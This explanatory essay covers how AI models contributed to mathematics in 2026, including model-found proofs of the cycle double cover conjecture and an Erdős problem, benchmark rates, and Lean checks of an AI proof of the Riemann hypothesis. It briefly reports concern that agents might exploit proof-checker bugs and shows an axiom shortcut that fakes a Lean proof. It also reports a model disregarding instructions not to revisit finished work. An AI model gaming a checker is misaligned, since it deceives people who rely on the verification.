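A proof assembled from many lemmas may well contain an error even when each lemma is probably right. Suppose that a proof depends on ten lemmas, that each is right with probability 0.9, and that errors in different lemmas are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For the whole proof to have a 90% chance of being right, each lemma would need to be right with probability about 0.99.

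In practice, errors are not independent. If a single misunderstanding of the problem caused all of them, they would tend to occur together, and the chance of a flawless proof could be as high as 0.9. Some errors can also be repaired, since a true lemma with a bad proof may only need a better proof. Still, the calculation shows why someone can find almost every part of a machine-written argument convincing and be wrong to trust the whole.

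The remedy is to check each lemma as it arrives. Lean can do this if someone formalizes the lemma, while QED relies on a second model. In the runs where GPT-5.5 did the checking, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists agreed with it on all 17. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If about 16% of the proofs a checker accepted were wrong, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of accepting 17 in a row without a mistake.

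People can also organize the work so that an error in one part affects less of the proof. In *The stability conjecture for the Bernoulli problem in dimension four*, Fernández-Real and Serra (2026) split a long proof into 105 blocks and developed them one at a time. One run of a model drafted each argument, and fresh runs looked for unjustified steps and circular reasoning. Software tracked which blocks depended on which. When the mathematicians changed an early definition, the models revised the later blocks that used it and reported any that no longer worked.

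### How much time does it save?

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, uses models often and estimates that they speed up research by at most about 15%, which is equivalent to eliminating about 13% of the work. In *Large Language Models in Math*, written in August, Pixton (2026) explains that the main bottleneck is personal understanding, which comes mostly from time spent thinking or talking to other mathematicians. Models save Pixton a good deal of time on writing code, formatting documents and finding papers, but those jobs never took up much of the working week.

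When trying to understand mathematics, Pixton finds models good at sanity checks but poor at explaining. Pixton might ask about a statement that could be false, one that surely has a standard proof Pixton has forgotten, or two apparent facts that seem to contradict each other. If the model has spotted something simple, its answer is quick to read. If it replies that the statement is true but needs a long argument, Pixton has to check the model instead, which may not be worth the trouble. Explanations tend to be either bloated with unimportant details or so condensed that they are wrong or meaningless. Pixton considers model-written summaries of papers especially dangerous because they leave out crucial assumptions, and would rather skim the introduction.

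Models have not helped Pixton much with solving hard problems outright. Many of Pixton's questions are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and models seem to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a statement. A year earlier, in the previous *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025) listed proofs, reading papers and learning mathematics as things that models did not help with at all, but by August 2026 some conversations with models had become a small net benefit to Pixton's understanding.

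Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth (2026), who work on the theory of machine learning, are far more enthusiastic in an essay for Amazon Science, *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*. In the summer of 2025 they took three weeks to write a 50-page paper that would normally have taken months. The paper was about a network of learning programs, each of which sees only some of the features of a shared dataset. They would tell an AI model what they believed and roughly why. For one theorem, they said that if the programs in a long enough chain together see all the features, one of them should soon get close to the best possible solution, and that the proof should use the fact that errors only shrink along the chain. The model turned this into exact definitions, a formal statement and a draft proof.

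They already knew the outline of the proofs, and the model filled in the details. It also proved a simple lemma that they had not thought of, which made their argument noticeably shorter. More recently, they say, models have contributed ideas that were crucial to their papers. But they estimate that the models' proofs are correct only about three-quarters of the time. If ten independent lemmas were each right that often, all ten would be right about 6% of the time, so this way of working depends on experts who can find the errors and get them fixed. The model also wasted time. It kept proposing to go back to a finished part of the project after they had told it not to, and it could get stuck for hours on a trivial piece of code.

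Fernández-Real and Serra also report that models saved them a lot of time. They had worked for more than a year without models, had an incomplete 30-page draft, and expected to need at least another year. With models they finished in three to four months. They call this a threefold acceleration, which is fair for the second stage, but the whole project took about 16 months instead of roughly two years. They gave the models thousands of instructions, often including a detailed plan for the proof. Several times they asked for new ideas instead, and were surprised to get no new mathematical insight.

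These are all people's own estimates, and Amazon, which sells AI services, published the most enthusiastic one. But I don't think the accounts conflict as much as you'd expect from the numbers.

Kearns and Roth, like Fernández-Real and Serra, had an outline before they started using a model, and much of the remaining work was writing out and checking details. Pixton is usually still trying to work out what is going on, and at that stage there are fewer details to give a model. Better models don't explain the difference in how much the models helped, since Pixton was using models a year newer than those used for the 50-page paper.

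The roles can also be reversed. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. The human author chose the problems, decided when to give up on one, ran the computations and caught many errors.

Models can also help mathematicians prove results they might not otherwise have pursued. Litt, in *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, describes a paper whose authors had shown that a certain quantity was either 50 or 51. That was enough for their theorem, but they were curious which it was. By working through examples, they themselves found a conjecture that would explain the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Think then proved it with an essentially correct argument that combined several obscure facts, which showed that the quantity is 50. Litt calls this a luxury, because the paper did not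 need the result and the authors might never have bothered without a model. They tried to improve other results in the paper in the same way, but got dozens of pages of incorrect arguments that were unpleasant to sort through.

### When is it worth asking?

Pixton gives an example of how those pages can use up the time a model saves. Pixton asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach, and it returned a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that Pixton had missed. Each of the other three rested on a believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. Pixton cared enough about the result to spend a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them, but then gave up and found a better argument to replace all three. In hindsight, Pixton would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest.

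A rough calculation shows why. Asking pays when the chance of getting a useful idea, multiplied by the hours it would save, is greater than the hours spent writing the question and reading the reply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an idea that saves 20 hours, and that the question takes half an hour to write:

| | Quarter-hour skim | Three-hour reading |
|---|---|---|
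| Average saving | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing the question | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Reading the reply | 0.25 hours | 3 hours |
| Average gain or loss | +1.25 hours | −1.5 hours |

With these numbers, a reading is worthwhile only if it takes less than an hour and a half. The three-hour reading would be worthwhile only if the chance of a useful idea were above 17.5%. The table optimistically assumes that a skim catches the idea as reliably as a careful reading. Pixton rarely gets anything as concrete as that observation from a model's proof attempt, and thinks asking is worthwhile mainly because the first paragraph or so might show a different perspective.

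Writing the question may be less of a burden than it appears. Pixton says setting out a problem carefully is worth doing anyway and often clears up the confusion before the model has answered. A serious reply can take up to three hours, so Pixton tends to ask just before a break or a change of task.

Reading proofs takes the most work, and Etingof suggests handing some of it to a second model. Before reading a proof, the mathematician gives it to that model, expresses scepticism and asks for a check. The mathematician then sends any objections back to the first model, and repeats the process until the first model gives up or the two agree. Agreement is not strong evidence that the proof is right, because models share training data and make similar mistakes. But the process will catch many bad proofs before anyone spends an afternoon reading them. Etingof also recommends asking for a worked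 example separately from the general proof, since an example is easier to check and more likely to be useful.

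## Which short proofs did models find that experts had missed?

Models sometimes find a complete proof, short enough to read in one sitting, of a statement that specialists have failed to prove for decades. Two such proofs from 2026 use tools that experts already had, so we can identify fairly precisely which step the experts had overlooked.

### A double cover for every graph

A *graph* is a set of points with edges joining some of them. A *cycle* is a route along edges that returns to its starting point without repeating any other point, and a *bridge* is an edge whose removal breaks the graph into more pieces. The cycle double cover conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. It excludes graphs with bridges because a cycle that crossed a bridge would have no way back.

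The graph that joins every pair of four points A, B, C and D has six edges and four triangles. Each edge lies on exactly two of the triangles (AB lies on ABC and ABD), so the four triangles form a cycle double cover. The three loops that visit all four points form another, because each loop leaves out a different pair of opposite edges, so every edge lies on exactly two loops.

Both covers come from methods graph theorists have long used. In a flat drawing with no crossings, every edge borders two regions, so the boundaries of the regions form a double cover. The four triangles are these boundaries, including that of the outer region. The three loops come from colouring. Suppose three edges meet at every point, and the edges can be coloured with three colours so that edges that meet have different colours. Then the edges of any two colours form cycles, and each edge is covered twice because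 its colour belongs to two of the three colour pairs.

Many graphs have no flat drawing and no such colouring. The Petersen graph, which has ten points, is the standard example. Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang proved in 1994 that the conjecture holds for every bridgeless graph that does not contain a version of the Petersen graph. Jaeger had narrowed the problem by observing that a smallest counterexample must have three edges at every point and no three-colouring. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, released in July 2026, lists these partial results and proves the full conjecture in three pages. It credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

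*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the graph theorist William Tutte as evidence that the problem had been open for at least 80 years. Most news reports called it 50 years old.

### How the proof works

A reduction that was already standard shows that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which three edges meet at every point. The proof then uses a theorem that Kilpatrick and Jaeger proved independently in the mid-1970s. In this theorem, the numbers 0 to 7 are added in binary without carrying, so that 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 2, 2 + 3 = 1, and any number plus itself is 0. With this addition, every edge of a graph without a bridge can be given a value from 1 to 7 so that the values at each point add up to 0.

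The new idea is to replace each edge's value with a pair of numbers that add up to it. The pairs have to fit together at every point, so that any number found in one of the three pairs there is in exactly two of them. In the graph on four points, this works:

| Edge | Value | Pair | Triangles containing the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 2, 3 | ABD, ABC |
| AC | 2 | 1, 3 | ACD, ABC |
| AD | 3 | 1, 2 | ACD, ABD |
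| BC | 3 | 0, 3 | BCD, ABC |
| BD | 2 | 0, 2 | BCD, ABD |
| CD | 1 | 0, 1 | BCD, ACD |

The edges whose pair contains 0 are BC, BD and CD, which form a triangle. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 give the other three triangles. In any graph that has suitable pairs, either none or two of the edges at each point carry a given number, so the edges that carry it form cycles. Every edge carries two numbers, so it lies on exactly two of the cycles.

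At a single point, suitable pairs are easy to find. If the edges there have values x, y and z, they can have the pairs {y, z}, {x, z} and {x, y} respectively. You can also *shift* the point, which means adding the same number to everything in its three pairs, and the pairs will still fit together. But every edge has two ends, and the pairs worked out at those ends may differ. In the example, shifting A, B, C and D by 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes them agree and gives the table above. Leaving every point unshifted also works, and gives the three loops. In a large graph, a shift that makes the pairs agree on one edge can make them disagree on another, so it isn't obvious that any set of shifts works for every edge.

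Suppose an edge has value x, and before any shifts the pair at one end is {y, z} and the pair at the other is {y′, z′}. The numbers in each pair differ by x, so the shifted pairs agree exactly when the two shifts add up to either y + y′ or y + y′ + x. If we use an extra unknown digit to record which of these it is, the condition becomes three linear equations, one for each binary digit, and we can look for the shifts using linear algebra.

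A system of such equations has a solution unless some selection of them adds up to 0 = 1. Suppose all the unknowns cancel in some selection, leaving 0 on the left, and call an edge *active* if the selection includes at least one of its equations. A short calculation shows that at each point, either all three edges are active and the point adds 1 to the right-hand side, or an even number are active and the point adds 0. The right-hand side can therefore be 1 only if the active edges have an odd number of ends in total, which is impossible because each edge has two ends. The shifts therefore exist, and the conjecture is true.

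OpenAI points out that a three-colouring already gives pairs of this kind, using only three of the numbers. So the proof can be seen as a relaxation of the colouring method that extends it from some graphs to every graph by allowing eight numbers instead of three.

### What the prompt asked for

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* shows that nobody suggested this approach to the model. The prompt let the model run up to 64 agents at once and told it to start them on different approaches, without telling most of them which approach was currently favoured. If an approach got stuck on a lemma as hard as the conjecture, the model had to mark it as blocked until an agent proposed something new. Other agents had to look for flaws in every candidate proof, and the model had to reject claims that an unproved step was "routine". An and colleagues and the First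 Proof referees also complained about such claims.

Much of the rest of the prompt was about persistence. It told the model to assume that a proof existed, ruled out partial results, and required at least eight hours of work "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The model needed just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes Andrew Sutherland's view that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. That fits many mathematicians' experience that models try to avoid open problems by pointing to earlier failures, but one successful run can't show which instructions mattered.

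Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, told Howlett that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years and that "surprisingly, the proof is short". He called it another impressive example of how AI tools are already changing research. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, also praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations.

### Why did graph theorists miss it?

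No graph theorist seems to have explained this in print. Sutherland guesses that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away from a problem, so it stays unsolved partly because people believe it is hard. Sutherland expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

I think this is only part of the explanation, because Alon is right that people did work on the conjecture. The theorem about edge values had been available for 50 years, and the rest is linear algebra that a good undergraduate could follow. The missing step was to look for pairs and treat the shifts as unknowns. Much of the earlier progress came from proving the conjecture for more graphs or showing what a counterexample would have to look like, and neither leads naturally to an argument that treats all graphs alike. But I am judging this in hindsight, which can make the route seem more obvious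 than it was.

Graph theorists soon rewrote the proof. Geelen (2026) had done so by 20 July, in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, to clarify it for himself, and said his version had no new insights. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) followed on 4 August and is meant for teaching advanced undergraduates. OpenAI's version singles out one of the three edges at each point, whereas Oum found a symmetric choice that treats all three equally. The description above uses Oum's choice.

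The theorem also completed the proof of a conjecture that Bondy made in 1980. He proposed that n/2 cycles are enough for a double cover of any graph that has n points, has three edges at each point and stays connected when any one point or edge is removed. The graph on four points is an exception, since two cycles cannot use its six edges twice. Lai, Yu and Zhang had already proved the conjecture on the assumption that such graphs have double covers, which the new theorem establishes. Oum also lists conjectures that remain open. The new proof sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, with no edge repeated within a group, and a stronger conjecture is that five groups are always enough. Another is that any sufficiently connected graph can be drawn on some surface, such as a sphere or a doughnut, so that the boundary of every region is a cycle. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* already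 follows up on the proof, and used GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable for drafts.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. Examples include the primes and the numbers from 100 to 199. To measure the size of a primitive set, number theorists add up 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. For the primes, this sum is about 1.64. Jared Lichtman proved in a paper published in 2023 that no primitive set has a larger sum.

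Problem 1196 concerns how large the sum can be when every member of the set is large. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The constant 1 cannot be lowered, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and their sum approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman also proved the best upper bound known before 2026, about 1.399.

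In spring 2026 Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof without further help. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) turned that proof into a general method. Its eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao.

The key step uses an old identity about the *von Mangoldt weights*. The weight of a number q is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The weights of all the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero weights are 2, 3 and 4, and their weights are log 2, log 3 and log 2. These add up to log 12, because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

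Dividing each weight by log n therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1. So they can serve as a rule for moving at random from a number to one of its divisors:

| From 12, divide by | Weight | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 6 | 28% |
| 3 | log 3 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | log 2 | 3 | 28% |

Repeating the rule until you reach 1 gives a path of numbers. Each number divides all the ones before it, so the path contains at most one member of any primitive set.

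To turn this into a bound, we can imagine water released at numbers from x upward and flowing down, splitting at each number in the proportions the rule gives. No drop passes through two members of the primitive set, so the total flow through the set is at most the amount released.

Choose the amounts so that the flow through every number n from x upward is exactly 1/(n log n). The flow through the primitive set is then exactly the sum we want to bound. For this to be possible, the water reaching n from above must never exceed 1/(n log n), since we can add water but not take it away. Alexeev and colleagues prove this with a short estimate. (They first restrict to finite sets, so that there is a highest number to start from.)

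It remains to find how much water was released, which is the amount that eventually crosses below x. Writing Λ(q) for the weight of q, the flow from nq down to n is

1/(nq log(nq)) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq))

For a fixed n below x, the sum of this quantity over every q with nq at least x is about 1/(n log x), by a standard estimate. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so adding up these results gives a total of about 1. The exact calculation gives 1 plus an error of at most a constant divided by log x, which is slightly stronger than the conjecture.

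### An old choice that nobody revisited

Alexeev and colleagues have explained what went wrong in this case. They observe that much of the earlier work, back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, can be seen as using a different rule, though nobody had described it that way. The rule is to always divide by the largest prime factor, so 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Used in the same way, it gives a bound of about 1.78.

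The old rule alone cannot give a bound below 1.78, because its bound also holds for a wider class of sets, some of which come arbitrarily close to 1.78. Lichtman lowered the bound to 1.399 by also using other information about primitive sets, building on several earlier papers. A proof that replaces the rule reaches 1 in about a page, and Alexeev and colleagues write that the method seems to have been overlooked since 1935.

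They add that a 1986 theorem by Richard Stanley, combined with a standard fact about linear programming, shows that any bound of this kind that is true for all primitive sets can be proved with this strategy, by choosing random chains of divisors in some suitable way. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the chains or guarantee that such a simple rule would be good enough. Still, someone who had connected it to this problem would have had a strong reason to try other rules.

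The method has since given a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes and settled a revised version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin, which specialists had long regarded as unifying the area. In another run, GPT-5.4 Pro used it to solve Erdős problem 1217, on long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. Przemek Chojecki, also working with GPT-5.4, used similar methods on problem 858. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky noticed that versions of the results hold for polynomials and permutations.

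People contributed more to some of these proofs than to others. For the new proof about the primes, they supplied the random rule and suggested the main estimates, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and checked the final version of every proof in the paper. Separately, the company Math Inc. used its agent Gauss to formalize the solution of problem 1196 in roughly 4,000 lines of Lean, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

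The method has limits. The rule sometimes divides by 4 or 8, so it can skip a primitive set. A step from 12 to 3, for example, misses all the numbers with exactly two prime factors, counted with repetition. Alexeev and colleagues therefore think the rule may not be the right tool for reducing the error further. They also see no useful way to apply it to a related Erdős problem about real numbers, which has no comparable divisor structure.

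### How typical are these successes?

Announcements of solved problems can't be used to work out how often models succeed, because they leave out the failures. Adamczewski (2026) makes this complaint in *OEIS Open* about several famous results from 2026, and adds that nobody outside the projects knows how much human insight guided the search. To measure a success rate, researchers have to fix the list of problems in advance.

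In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference database. The system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It keeps a collection of partly finished Lean proofs, has copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro alter them, and favours the most promising. In August, Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models with a few basic tools. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test of 68 better-known conjectures, also stated in Lean, including the question of how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

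The First Proof tests use problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Abouzaid and colleagues ran the second batch from 28 May to 1 June on systems that used only publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 Pro. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the results of the third batch, which the organisers released on 14 October.

| Problems | When, and with which models | Solved |
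|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős problems | May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 (9%) |
| The same 492 | August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | 147 (30%) |
| A random 100 of these | August 2026, Claude Fable 5, up to $200 each | 44 (44%) |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | September 2026, pre-release GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) |
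| 10 unpublished, second batch | May–June 2026, four systems combined | 7 |
| 10 unpublished, third batch | October 2026, ProofCouncil | 9 |
| 10 unpublished, third batch | October 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 7 |

The rates for the Erdős problems are the most relevant here, because most of the other open problems in the table had attracted less attention. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Gemini to pick OEIS conjectures that were interesting but not famous. Adamczewski found that one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and that 47% concerned sequences whose entries listed no links or references. A proof of one of these conjectures is a new result, but probably not one that experts had looked for and missed.

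The low rates probably understate what models can do with Erdős problems, however. A model working in Lean has to find an argument and also formalize it, so it can fail even when its idea is right. GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 in ordinary mathematical prose. The results are also a few months old, and the success rate on the OEIS conjectures more than tripled between two tests published three months apart. Adamczewski's software was much simpler than AlphaProof Nexus and cost about the same for each solved conjecture, so the newer models probably account for most of the improvement. Giving them access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference to the rate, but each tenfold increase in spending raised it by about ten percentage points.

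The First Proof rates are much higher partly because of how the organisers chose the problems. Every problem had a known proof, of at most eight pages in the second batch and twelve in the third. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether a short proof exists. However, the organisers made the second batch harder by testing candidate problems on several models beforehand, none of which solved any of the final ten. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading the combined result for that batch as a 70% score for one system, or pooling it with the result for the third batch, which used different problems and scoring.

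Abouzaid and colleagues report that, in the second batch, systems found arguments different from the human ones for three problems, and that one of these, on random differential equations, impressed the referees. But models did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published earlier. Several answers copied that paper's terminology and labels without citing it, which referees would have treated as plagiarism if a person had done it. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

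The October study by Jenne and colleagues, described earlier for its counterexamples, comes closest to a random sample of current research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed answers to 82 of the 200 conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to 26 of the remaining 118, and GPT-6 Astra Pro to 17 of the last 92.

Many of the proofs that passed the models' own review were not discoveries like GPT-5.4 Pro's. Some followed almost immediately from known results. Nine proved conjectures that had already been settled in a later preprint, although three of those nine contained an independent argument. The models also rarely introduced new concepts. Of the 410 answers across all three rounds, including failures, 340 contained no definition of the model's own. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solution to problem 1196 also needed no new concept, only a better choice of probabilities.

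Any one attempt is still unlikely to produce a short proof of a well-studied conjecture, and a mathematician who gives a model a single Erdős problem will probably not get a solution. But a success rate of 2.5% yields nine solutions from a list of 353 problems, so a company that can afford to try the whole list will regularly have results to announce.

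## How far can a proof be trusted if nobody has read it?

Anyone who doubts the three-page proof about double covers can read it and look for a mistake. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can check that way. He had used the company's model Claude to prove it, and he published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced that the proof was correct, although nobody could explain it from start to finish.

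### What the hypothesis states

Primes thin out as numbers grow. Near a large number t, about one whole number in every log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/log t over the numbers up to x (strictly, integrating it) therefore gives an expected count of primes:

| x | Primes up to x | Expected count | Gap | √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 1,000 |
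| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | 31,623 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | 1,000,000 |

The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap never exceeds some fixed multiple of √x log x, however large x is. The values in the table are consistent with this, but no table could prove it, because a table covers only finitely many values of x.

Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

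ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is how the function encodes the primes. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function extends naturally to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for reasons mathematicians have long understood. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the gap in the table, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A single zero with real part 0.8 would eventually produce gaps of roughly x to the power 0.8, far larger than √x. As Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume no such zero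 exists.

Alpöge's library proves five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalized version for *Dirichlet L-functions*. These are sums like the one above, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The zeros of this example control how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often covers much broader families of functions, which the release does not include. Within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to one such case, the "extended" hypothesis for whole families of number fields. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, that result is so far conditional on three published theorems.

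### What Alpöge released

Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but found no comments to guide a reader. The archive is about 34 times as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

The note gives only fragments of the mathematics, which Maier summarises. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a long chain of *theta lifts*, a standard way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and says he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

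The note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had decided not to publish because it was unreadable. Three days later he wrote on X that the number was a "joke". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had deliberately made the text as long as possible, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that he suspected most of it was unnecessary. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Even at a page every two minutes, which is faster than anyone reads research mathematics, finishing it would take 50 weeks of 40 hours each.

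McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known people in formalized mathematics, who told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians were in a better position after the four-colour theorem was proved, because Appel and Haken could explain their strategy to anyone who asked and left only the case-checking to a computer. With the Riemann hypothesis, people have to reconstruct the strategy from the code and a few pages of hints.

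### What a Lean check establishes

According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, how carefully to check a Lean proof depends on whether you wrote it, got it from someone you trust, or got it from someone who may be trying to trick you. With 17 million lines of model-written code, it makes sense to check as carefully as in the last case, even if nobody suspects a trick.

When someone compiles a Lean file, Lean converts each proof into a fully explicit list of logical steps and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks every step against a fixed set of rules. If the kernel is correct, it will reject an invalid proof even if other parts of the system have bugs. In the proof about odd numbers, for example, the command `ring` looks for an algebraic argument, which the kernel then checks. A bug in `ring` could make it fail to find a proof, but couldn't make the kernel accept a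 false one. Similarly, it doesn't matter how Claude came up with a step, or whether it "understood" anything, as long as the step obeys the rules.

However, the kernel only checks that a theorem follows from the assumptions in the code, and anyone can add an assumption. With Mathlib loaded, these two lines compile:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
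```

One check is to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows related objects to be treated as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, shows these three as the permitted axioms in the settings for a tool called Comparator. If the list includes anything else, such as `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, then the theorem has not been proved from the three standard axioms alone.

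The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious kernel bugs for years, until AI models became good at looking for them. Discoveries then spiked briefly in 2026, both in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. At the same time, some people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

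The usual precaution is to export the proof to a plain data file and run it through several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. A bug in one checker will probably not be in the others. But they all implement the same logic, so this would not help if the logic were inconsistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as reassurance. Werner's paper shows how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets, so a contradiction in that related logic would produce a contradiction in the extended set theory.

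Over the summer, Breitner built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is sound. An earlier attempt, which justified every step in set theory, could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Con-leche was ready just in time for Alpöge's release. Someone still has to check the proof about con-leche, so a sceptic can always ask for another checker. But a proof of a false statement would pass every checker only if several unrelated programs all had errors that let it through, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it has no such errors.

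### One day in November

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), set out the results on 21 November. The table combines them with details that Maier gives:

| What might be wrong | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code has errors or only works on one machine | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
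| It assumes something unproved | Listed the axioms behind all five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| It uses an altered copy of Mathlib | Compared the files byte by byte | Identical |
| It proves a subtly different statement | Compared the theorem with Mathlib's hypothesis, using two tools | Exact match |
| It exploits a bug in Lean's kernel | Ran other checkers | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all accepted it |
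| Malicious code interferes with the checking | Checked an exported file that cannot run as a program | Accepted |

The statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of these checks and published the files, told Scientific American that the chance of "anything fishy" was approximately zero.

Some people were still cautious. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the exported proof as a whole. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the official Comparator run, which was also unfinished. Maier also notes that some of the code skips checks that Lean normally performs before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so agreement from other checkers matters more than usual.

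Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo reran the whole check from Alpöge's archive on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and Lean's kernel accepted each one. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, examined the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the five theorems depend on and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a far shorter Lean proof of the same five statements, and by the next day it had passed a complete Comparator run with six kernels. The shorter proof rewrites Alpöge's, so it is not an independent discovery, but it is a complete formal proof and would stand even if someone found a flaw in the original.

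Twelve referees spent years checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture that was much shorter than AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they stopped at 99% certainty. I think the evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true was already stronger than that after a single day. The Clay Mathematics Institute still has to decide whether its $1 million prize should go to someone who solved the problem with AI. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying in early December that "we haven't decided".

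### A correct proof of the wrong statement

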